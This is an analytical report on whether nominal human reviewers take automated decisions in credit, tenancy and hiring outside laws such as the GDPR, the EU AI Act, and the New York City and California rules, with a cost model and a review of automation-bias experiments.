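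It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to a firm that runs its own system. The CJEU emphasised that three parties were involved, and the gap in legal protection it was concerned about does not arise in the same way when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision. But the court's definition of a decision does not depend on the number of companies. If it did, a bank could avoid the SCHUFA ruling by bringing its scoring in-house.

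Austria's Supreme Administrative Court faced this situation two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The country's public employment service had planned to use a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups that affected the support they would get. A lower court had held that the program fell outside Article 22 because counsellors had the final say. The higher court overturned that ruling and sent the case back, because whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the program's results would guide the counsellors in practice, even if they formally made the decision.

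The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claimed trade secrecy had to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh the competing interests.

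An explanation of that kind applies a but-for test to the data. Carmen Arroyo could have learned from one that the result would have been different without the shoplifting charge, and she could then have challenged the charge. The explanation does not show whether a reviewer would have refused the application without the score, so it is more useful for correcting an error than for proving who caused a loss.

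### Why a reviewer does not change a system's class under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before anyone uses them to decide a case. Its strictest rules, apart from bans, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has to classify its system before selling it.

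The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that a person's involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change what a system is for. Classification depends on the intended purpose, as it appears in the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. A provider whose sales material promotes the product to recruiters cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding hiring in its terms of service.

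This removes the simplest use of a nominal reviewer, but it makes the list in Annex III very important. The list does not mention tenant screening by private landlords, so a system that rejected renters like Mikhail Arroyo would normally be outside it, unless the system also assessed their creditworthiness. Software that applies only fixed rules written by people may not be an AI system under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

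A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system does one of four limited jobs. The draft guidelines give examples of each:

| Exemption | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the assessor |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
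| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result for a particular applicant |

The reviewer's role can matter here only as evidence of what the system does. The third exemption requires a person to finish an assessment before the system compares it with others, and a "proper" human review before the comparison can change anything. The European Commission describes this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers the material behind the original assessment. This reverses the usual order of a joint decision, in which the system produces a recommendation and a person then responds to it.

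Bauer reads the draft as keeping a system in the high-risk class when the added reviewer has no real power to reverse its result. Under the draft's broader general rule, a system whose task is to produce a recommendation on the individual case is not exempt even if a reviewer has full power to overturn it, because such a recommendation "plays a decisive role" in the assessment. The invented firm's system would therefore be classified the same way whether its reviewers were careful or nominal.

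Most cases do not need this analysis, because under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles people is high-risk whatever its task. A program that ranks job applicants by predicted performance, or borrowers by likelihood of repayment, uses their personal data to evaluate them. This is profiling, so the program's provider cannot use the exemptions.

The exemptions assume that the system does not "materially influence" the outcome, a phrase Colorado's legislators also used. Under the AI Act, a system materially influences a decision if it affects the decision's substance and thereby its outcome, but the draft's test depends mainly on the system's intended task. A regulator would therefore not need to know what unaided reviewers would have decided in any of the 4,750 wrongly refused cases. A provider also cannot avoid the class by splitting one system into modules that each look harmless,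 because the European Commission would assess them together if their combined output influences individual decisions.

Providers still judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They have to document their reasons before putting the product on the market and register it in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the product and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so details of the draft may change.

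### The duty to provide effective oversight

Once a system is classed as high-risk under the AI Act, human oversight is an obligation rather than a way to avoid regulation. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

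Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A nominal reviewer at the invented firm has a working button but lacks the knowledge to use it well, because she cannot learn much about an applicant in ten seconds. After several hundred files, she may also struggle to keep her attention on the task. Even if the provider designed an excellent override function and the firm trained her to use it, she would still approve nearly everything at that pace.

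Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as apparently the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but questions whether the duty should fall on providers. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and psychological research traces it partly to motivation and organisation as well as to the system's design. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not set the number of files a reviewer must finish in an hour.

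Awareness is also a modest goal, since someone may know about a tendency and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They also argue that a reviewer's over-reliance on a system is hard to prove, because proving it usually requires knowing what the right decision was. The invented example states the number of errors, but a regulator inspecting a real lender would have to estimate it, perhaps by having experts re-examine a sample of files.

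They suggest that the EU's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, and only one relevant standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

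Once these rules apply, they should help some people whom Article 22 leaves out. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither right depends on the decision being solely automated, so a job applicant could use them even if a person signed the refusal. Until the rules apply, a European applicant who faces a nominal reviewer has to rely mainly on SCHUFA, the reasoning in the Uber case or the GDPR's general rights of access.

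### Britain's test and the proposal to change Article 22

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

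The wording puts into statute what European regulators had said only in guidance, and it should prevent a ten-second signature from counting as human involvement. The reference to profiling brings in part of the SCHUFA reasoning, because a court has to consider how far the decision relied on the profile even if a person took part. But the reliance on profiling is only one of several considerations, and British courts do not have to follow EU judgments delivered after Brexit. A British credit agency could still argue that its score is only an input to the lender's decision.

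The Act also relaxed the rule itself. British organisations may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Critics can fairly call this a loss of protection, but it also gives firms less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because most decisions are now lawful without one. In those cases, a firm that added one would save only the cost of the safeguards, and would risk a finding that the safeguards had been required.

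The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package on data law. The proposal would restate Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal and did not alter Article 22.

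If lawmakers adopted the change, a lender could more safely admit that its software makes the decision, and would then have to offer refused customers an explanation and, on request, a human review. That might serve customers better than having a reviewer spend ten seconds signing off every file, because a reviewer who sees only contested cases can spend more time on each. At the invented firm, careful review of every application takes 16,700 hours, which would allow about 50 minutes for each of the 20,000 refusals. But review on request would protect only people who knew to ask, and an applicant with a false record may see no reason to contest a refusal until someone explains what the record says.

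## How thresholds change a firm's choice of review

Some thresholds let a firm leave a statute's scope by adding a reviewer, and others take no account of the reviewer. A firm that knows which kind it faces can work out what each type of review would cost before it decides how much to spend. For the invented firm with 100,000 applications a year, the calculation is:

Total cost = review cost + (uncorrected errors × expected liability per error) + compliance cost, if the statute applies

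Suppose reviewers cost $1 a minute, complying with the statute costs $500,000 a year, and the firm expects to pay an average of $200 for each wrongful refusal it fails to correct. Most people it wrongly refuses will never make a claim, so the $200 average might come from one in 50 recovering $10,000. Nominal review then costs about $17,000 a year and careful review $1 million.

The firm could face any of these rules:

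- Under a signature rule, any reviewer takes the firm outside the statute and cuts its expected liability to $40 per error. Liability could fall this far because refused applicants no longer get a notice, so fewer of them sue, and because the reviewer can testify that she would have refused them anyway.
- Under a neutral rule, a reviewer changes neither the statute's scope nor the liability for each error.
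- Under a quality rule, careful review takes the firm outside the statute but nominal review does not. Liability stays at $200 per error.

| Rule | No review | Nominal review | Careful review | Wrongful refusals left by the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | $1.5m | $0.21m | $1.08m | 4,750 |
| Neutral | $1.5m | $1.47m | $1.9m | 4,750 |
| Quality | $1.5m | $1.47m | $1.4m | 2,000 |

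Under the signature rule, nominal review saves the firm about $1.29 million compared with no review. Only $50,000 of that comes from the 250 errors that reviewers catch. The rest comes from avoiding the compliance cost and paying less for the 4,750 errors that remain, so nominal review works almost entirely as a liability shield. Upgrading to careful review would cost another $983,000 and save only $110,000 in liability.

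The neutral rule removes that reward. Nominal review now saves only $33,000 compared with no review, all of it from catching errors. It is still the cheapest option, though, and careful review costs $433,000 more. A broad threshold, which covers the firm whatever its reviewers do, can therefore end the legal advantage of nominal review without making careful review worth the cost to the firm. It does give the 4,750 people whom the firm wrongly refuses whatever notices, explanations and appeals the statute provides.

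Only the quality rule leads this firm to choose careful review, and the margin is a slim $67,000.

### The break-even liability

Under the neutral rule, the compliance cost is the same for every option and drops out of the comparison. If L is the expected liability per error, nominal and careful review cost the same when:

16,667 + 4,750L = 1,000,000 + 2,000L

L = 983,333 ÷ 2,750 ≈ $358

So the break-even liability is the extra cost of careful review divided by the number of extra errors it catches. Above $358 per error, careful review is cheaper. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

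| Assumption changed | Break-even liability per error |
|---|---|
| None | $358 |
| Reviewers cost $0.50 a minute | $179 |
| Careful reviewers catch 2,000 errors instead of 3,000 | $562 |
| The system makes 500 errors instead of 5,000, and reviewers catch the same shares | $3,576 |
| Reviewers look only at the 20,000 recommended refusals | $72 |

Careful review is much harder to justify on cost when the system is more accurate. If the system made only 500 errors, the firm would spend the same $983,000 to spare 275 more people a wrongful refusal. That may be a poor use of the money, but a firm can't be sure its system is this accurate unless somebody properly examines at least a sample of files.

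The last row matters most in practice. All the errors in this example are wrongful refusals, so reviewers gain nothing by rereading approvals. If they check only recommended refusals, careful review costs $200,000 and the break-even point falls. Under the neutral rule, the firm's liability of $200 per error is well above that point, so careful review is cheaper overall than nominal review. Under the signature rule, its liability is $40 per error, which is below even the lower break-even point, so nominal review is still cheaper. If the law gives a ten-second signature the same protection as careful review, a firm can have no financial reason to pay for careful review even when it is inexpensive.

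The model leaves out several costs. Reviewers can turn correct recommendations into wrong decisions, and bad publicity can cost more than a lawsuit. A lender that turns away good customers also loses their business, whether or not it is legally liable. If each customer would have brought in $160 of profit, the lender would lose a total of $360 per error, and careful review of every file would be just worth its cost under the neutral rule. An employer with 200 qualified applicants for one job loses almost nothing by wrongly refusing one, so its incentive to check depends much more on the law.

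### What the economics of liability adds

The break-even calculation resembles the negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability. Careful review costs the invented firm $358 for each additional wrongful refusal it prevents. Losing a job, an apartment or a loan usually costs the applicant more than that, so nominal review looks careless by Hand's test, but the firm chooses it because it expects to pay only $200.

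To close this kind of gap, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay for it. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $10,000 and one victim in 50 recovers, each successful claimant would receive $500,000, and the firm's expected liability would rise from $200 to $10,000. Few courts would award so much for one lost apartment. An easier way to narrow the gap is to increase the number of people who can claim, which notices and explanations help to do.

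The neutral rule also makes the firm pay for every error, however careful its reviewers were. Under negligence law, a firm that took proper care owes nothing for the 2,000 errors that remain. Moving from nominal to careful review would then remove its liability for all 4,750 errors, and the break-even point would fall from $358 to about $207.

Marcel Kahan questioned this reasoning in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989). A careless party owes damages only for harm that proper care would have prevented. If courts could identify the 2,750 people whom careful review would have saved, the firm would pay only them, and the break-even point would return to $358.

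Courts usually cannot identify which applicants careful review would have spared, so they apply the more-likely-than-not standard. All 4,750 applicants can meet it here, and the break-even award is $207. If careful reviewers could catch only 2,000 errors, no applicant could meet the standard on the group figures alone. Careful review would then never pay for itself, however large the award, even though it would still spare 1,750 people a year.

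*Liability for Robots II* (2022), by Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, proposes that operators pay for accidents caused by their own negligence and manufacturers pay for the rest. In the example, a firm with careful reviewers would owe nothing, and the developer would pay for the 2,000 errors its reviewers missed. Both the firm and the developer would have a reason to improve. However, courts must be able to tell careful operators from careless ones, and a firm's records may not allow this.

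### Workday's model bill

Software vendors also have a stake in the threshold, since a product is easier to sell if it brings no compliance costs. Workday, the vendor that Derek Mobley is suing, circulated a model bill among state legislators. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported in 2024 that a line from this bill had appeared, with slight changes, in the legislation of at least six states. The line limited the rules to tools specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision.

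The Record identified bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington that closely resembled central parts of the model. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. Legislators were sharing drafts, so the wording could have reached those two states through legislators elsewhere. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington bill, said he had worked with Workday and several other technology companies. He argued that states should avoid giving businesses conflicting rules.

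Critics objected that no employer would admit that software controlled its decisions, and that the bills required no independent audit to check. Matt Scherer of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology called the wording "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that an employer who claimed to be outside the law would not even have to tell workers about the tool. The bills also gave workers no right to sue under them, so in the cost model they would have added little to the expected liability per error. Their main effect on a firm would have been a compliance cost, which it could avoid by saying that software did not control its decisions.

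Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed human uses AI-driven insights, remains in control and "is accountable for a final decision". It also defended impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, as a "tried and tested tool".

The distinction is sensible and resembles the one that California's privacy regulators later adopted. But the disputed line tested only what role someone had designed or modified the tool to play, which reveals little about whether the person who signs is informed or in control. A statute based on Workday's stated principle would have had to specify what a reviewer must know and do.

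*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, later measured how far the model bill had spread by comparing it with 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Software split each text into sentences and scored the similarity of sentence pairs by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. The study classed a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model bill scored 80 percent or more against its text.

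Their results largely matched The Record's list, except that Connecticut's SB 2 fell below their threshold and they added Oklahoma's HB 3835. Three bills qualified in 2023, five in 2024 and one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the decline, though nine bills are too few to say much about causes.

Counting similar sentences can also miss the most important kind of borrowing, because a legislator who copies only one definition will fall below the threshold, even though that definition may decide which firms the law covers. Connecticut's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Virginia's HB 747 also used the words "controlling factor" but appears on neither list.

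Some later state bills waived their requirements where there was "sufficient human review", according to a 2025 news story excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. Consumer groups argued that one person approving the system's outputs without checking them would be enough to qualify for the waiver. Workday endorsed the legislators' effort, but it lost momentum when Virginia's governor vetoed one bill and the Texas sponsor cut his back sharply.

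This is direct evidence of what one large vendor wanted the law to say. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, because the "controlling factor" threshold never became law, so no employer had to adapt its hiring to it.

### Missing audits in New York City

New York City is a better test because employers there have had to decide since July 2023 whether its hiring law applies to them. Employers outside the city's weighting rule do not have to commission a bias audit, post the results or notify candidates.

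For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). Surveys suggest that automated hiring tools are common among large employers, so these numbers look very low.

Wright and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating the other employers as lawbreakers. An employer with no audit on its website might:

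- use no automated hiring tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope;
- still be looking for an auditor or waiting for one to finish;
- have an audit but keep it private to reduce its legal risk;
- have sent the notice to candidates by email or post;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

In a situation of "null compliance", outsiders can count the firms that comply but not the firms that break the law. Only one of the seven explanations concerns the law's scope, and an employer could have several reasons for thinking the law doesn't apply to it. The figure of 18 out of 391 therefore doesn't measure how many firms used a human reviewer to avoid the law.

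Other searches also found few audits. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) identified 19, five of them from vendors that the law does not require to have an audit. Gerchick and co-authors (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024. That is more, but still few for a city with many thousands of employers.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues examined reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a figure below 0.8 can lead to a discrimination claim. Employers with bad results may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply. If so, being covered by the law may cost an employer much more than the auditor's fee, because the audit could give evidence to a future claimant.

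The closest thing to direct evidence of employers' reasoning comes from the auditors and lawyers who advised them. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black for *NYC AI Audit Law* (Cybersecurity Law Report, September 2023) that several clients dropped their audits after the city published its final definition in April 2023, explaining that "they had enough substantial human involvement". James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, had also heard from organisations that did not consider their tools decisive enough to require an audit.

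White's account is useful because the clients had been preparing for audits and stopped when the definition changed, so the threshold probably affected their decision. But the account is second-hand, the clients are anonymous, and White could not have known how closely every recruiter read each file. He also doesn't describe anyone hiring reviewers or shortening reviews to fall outside the law. The employers may simply have reexamined their existing process and concluded that the law didn't cover it.

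In the cost model, the firm sees the rule and then chooses a type of review. The model omits the possibility that the firm will instead reclassify its existing process as outside the rule. Reclassification costs almost nothing, so a firm may prefer it even to ten-second review. It may also be honest. For example, a recruiter who already interviewed every candidate and gave the interview more weight than the score had good reason to think the final rule did not cover her employer.

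Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at Luminos Law, told Fleischer-Black that many companies could reasonably say AI helped them handle large numbers of applications without outweighing other factors. But he added that recruiters often will not manually review all of the lowest-ranked applications. The ranking works like an automatic refusal for the applicants they skip.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, mainly auditors, and concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) also reported that most employers had decided the law did not apply to them. "Most" is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody knows how many employers use the relevant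 tools. Auditors also earn more when a law covers more firms, so their complaints should be treated with some caution.

The evidence supports the claim that some employers cited human involvement as their reason for not publishing audits, and that a narrower definition made this easier. Critics usually go further and say that employers introduced nominal review for this purpose, but that is an inference from the employers' incentives. None of these researchers observed recruiters at work. Testing the inference would require data on the time spent on each file and the override rate before and after April 2023, or internal messages explaining why a firm changed its process.

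The city was poorly placed to collect such evidence. Wright and colleagues note that enforcement depended on complaints and that they knew of none when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its compliance reviews were inaccurate. An employer that wrongly classified itself as exempt had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

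### California's narrower definition

California's regulators had heard about New York's experience when they narrowed their own threshold in 2025. They explained in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that they wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. They left open the possibility of revisiting the definition.

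In May 2025 the agency projected that the cost of the rules on automated decisions would fall by 83 percent, according to the National Law Review. Its final statement put the cost of the whole regulatory package at $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $9.7 billion. The narrower definition explains only part of that reduction. The agency had also cut its estimate of the hours needed for a cybersecurity audit and corrected an earlier assumption about what businesses already do. These audits make up 71 percent of the remaining cost, while the rules on automated decisions make up 9 percent, or about $448 million.

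The estimate of how many firms the narrower rules cover is rough. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts 52,326 businesses under the package as a whole. The agency expected the narrower rules to affect 10 percent of them, or 5,233 firms, citing its own "knowledge and expertise". The statement does not separately estimate how many firms might add reviewers to leave the rules' scope.

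Dividing $448 million by 5,233 firms gives an average of about $86,000 per firm over ten years, or $8,600 a year. At $1 a minute, $8,600 would pay for 143 hours of review, but careful review at the invented firm takes 16,700 hours. Because it handles 100,000 applications, the firm would presumably pay more than the average to comply, and the official figure leaves out any lawsuits that notices might prompt. But under the quality rule, the firm chooses careful review only if compliance costs more than about $433,000. If its compliance cost were anywhere near California's average, the exemption would give it very little reason to review every file carefully.

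This makes firms less likely to improve their reviews to qualify for the exemption. It also means an honest firm may find it cheaper to comply than to qualify, in which case its applicants keep their notices and rights. A firm is most tempted to claim the exemption when it can do so without changing anything.

The agency did not put a value on what applicants lose under the narrower rules. It estimated that the whole package would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from reduced cybercrime, and attributed them only to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It said that gains such as transparency and consumer control were real but could not yet be quantified. Its figures can therefore show that narrowing the definition saved businesses money, but not whether the savings outweighed what applicants lost. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, called the economic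 analysis "paper-thin" and said that the rules would lead to job losses.

Critics of the narrower definition told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies would give a person a token role and then classify themselves as exempt, and cited New York City as a precedent. Some asked the agency to say explicitly that reviewers must have sufficient authority, resources and time. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" if it uses the technology in a way the regulations cover. It declined to add the proposed wording because a reviewer already has to analyse the output, which includes "devoting the necessary time and resources".

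That reply helps applicants as an interpretation of the rule, because a firm whose reviewers spend ten seconds on each file would struggle to argue that it had given them the time they needed. The agency also rejected a request from the opposite side to accept having a knowledgeable reviewer available instead of requiring someone to review each result. Accepting it would have let a firm fall outside the rules while nobody looked at most of its decisions.

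But the critics also worried that a firm could certify itself out of scope without being caught, even if the law didn't allow it. On that point, the California Privacy Protection Agency mainly referred to its existing power to enforce the law. An applicant who receives no notice is unlikely to complain about the quality of a review she doesn't know about.

The cost model gives a rough idea of how strong enforcement would have to be. Suppose the invented firm faces the quality rule and keeps its nominal reviewers but claims they are careful. If nobody checks, it pays about $0.97 million a year, compared with $1.4 million for careful review. If getting caught only means paying the $500,000 compliance cost, pretending is cheaper unless the chance of detection exceeds 87 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the regulator would also need to impose a fine of about $3.8 million to remove that advantage.

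New York City's fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 a day. That comes to about $547,000 over a year if the city counts one violation per tool, though the law is unclear on this. With fines of that size added to the compliance cost, the firm would still do better by pretending if its chance of getting caught were below 41 percent.

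## Experiments on how reviewers use machine advice

The cost model used invented figures for how many errors reviewers catch. In practice, the value a firm gets from paying for review depends on what reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and recent experiments have looked for it in doctors, recruiters and bank staff.

### How to measure automation bias

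In the basic experiment, one group decides a series of cases with advice that is sometimes correct and sometimes deliberately wrong, while a second group decides the same cases without advice. Suppose 30 percent of the unaided group give a particular wrong answer, compared with 50 percent of the advised group when the advice recommends it. The advice accounts for about 20 percentage points of error. This comparison applies the but-for test to a group, using the unaided group's decisions to estimate what would have happened without the advice rather than imagining it.

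*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. People make errors of commission when they act on incorrect guidance, such as when a reviewer signs a wrongful refusal that the system recommended. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, such as when a recruiter never opens a good file because the system ranked it 600th. An experiment that shows people only positive recommendations will miss errors of omission.

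*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias more simply, by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. But people also agree with advice because it is right, or because they would have made the same mistake without it.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI assistance. The AI prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120, or 78 percent. That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the unassisted diagnosis was wrong too. Only 12 readings changed from right to wrong, or 10 percent of those in which the AI erred. People often misjudge the cases that a model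 gets wrong, and a patient in one of the 81 would have trouble proving that the AI made any difference.

### Doctors given faulty advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

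*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

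Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average gap of 14 points. If the errors caused the whole gap, the effect was about 28 points. The doctors had more than twelve minutes per case, longer than the careful reviewers at the invented firm, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

The trial had no unaided group, however, so we can't tell how the doctors would have scored alone. The gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lack of help from good advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

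The best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Here too, the baseline is accuracy with correct advice.

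In another 2023 study, Wang and colleagues attributed to automation bias 45.5 percent of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. This percentage excludes errors that the AI prevented, so it could be high even if the AI prevented many more errors than it caused.

People may also defer to advice whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy under either label. Replacing the model with a junior colleague's notes might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

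### Hiring advice that carries a bias

In hiring there is often no single correct answer, so researchers look for a shift across many choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online in the United States to pick candidates for 16 jobs, including housekeeper and nurse practitioner, and got usable data from 528 of them. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, with work histories that other volunteers had rated about equally good. Two of these were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and anyone who left him out had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

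Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate level was based on the behaviour of real language models. The severely biased recommendations included only candidates from one group. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one other.

| Simulated recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
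|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted towards them in some conditions.

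However, four of the candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker without making a worse hire. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would choose a worse candidate because a machine told them to. In 345 of 2,300 trials, participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the system never recommended, which suggests inattention rather than deference. Wilson and colleagues excluded these trials.

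Because of the tiebreaker problem, careful review can fail to prevent discrimination. A reviewer could spend an hour on each of these CVs and find nothing wrong with any single recommendation, because the bias appears only across many decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places the monitoring of group fairness in a separate layer of oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks. The person who signs individual refusals usually does not have access to those results.

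In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a larger experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier volunteered to do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

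One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals knew which model was advising them, and the researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models about equally, but not closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgment to a system's advice even when the system is more reliable.

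The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Deciding alone, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. A reviewer who rejects a system's clear favourite nearly half the time looks independent by any ordinary standard, but can still pass on a bias if the advice modestly influences every decision in the same direction.

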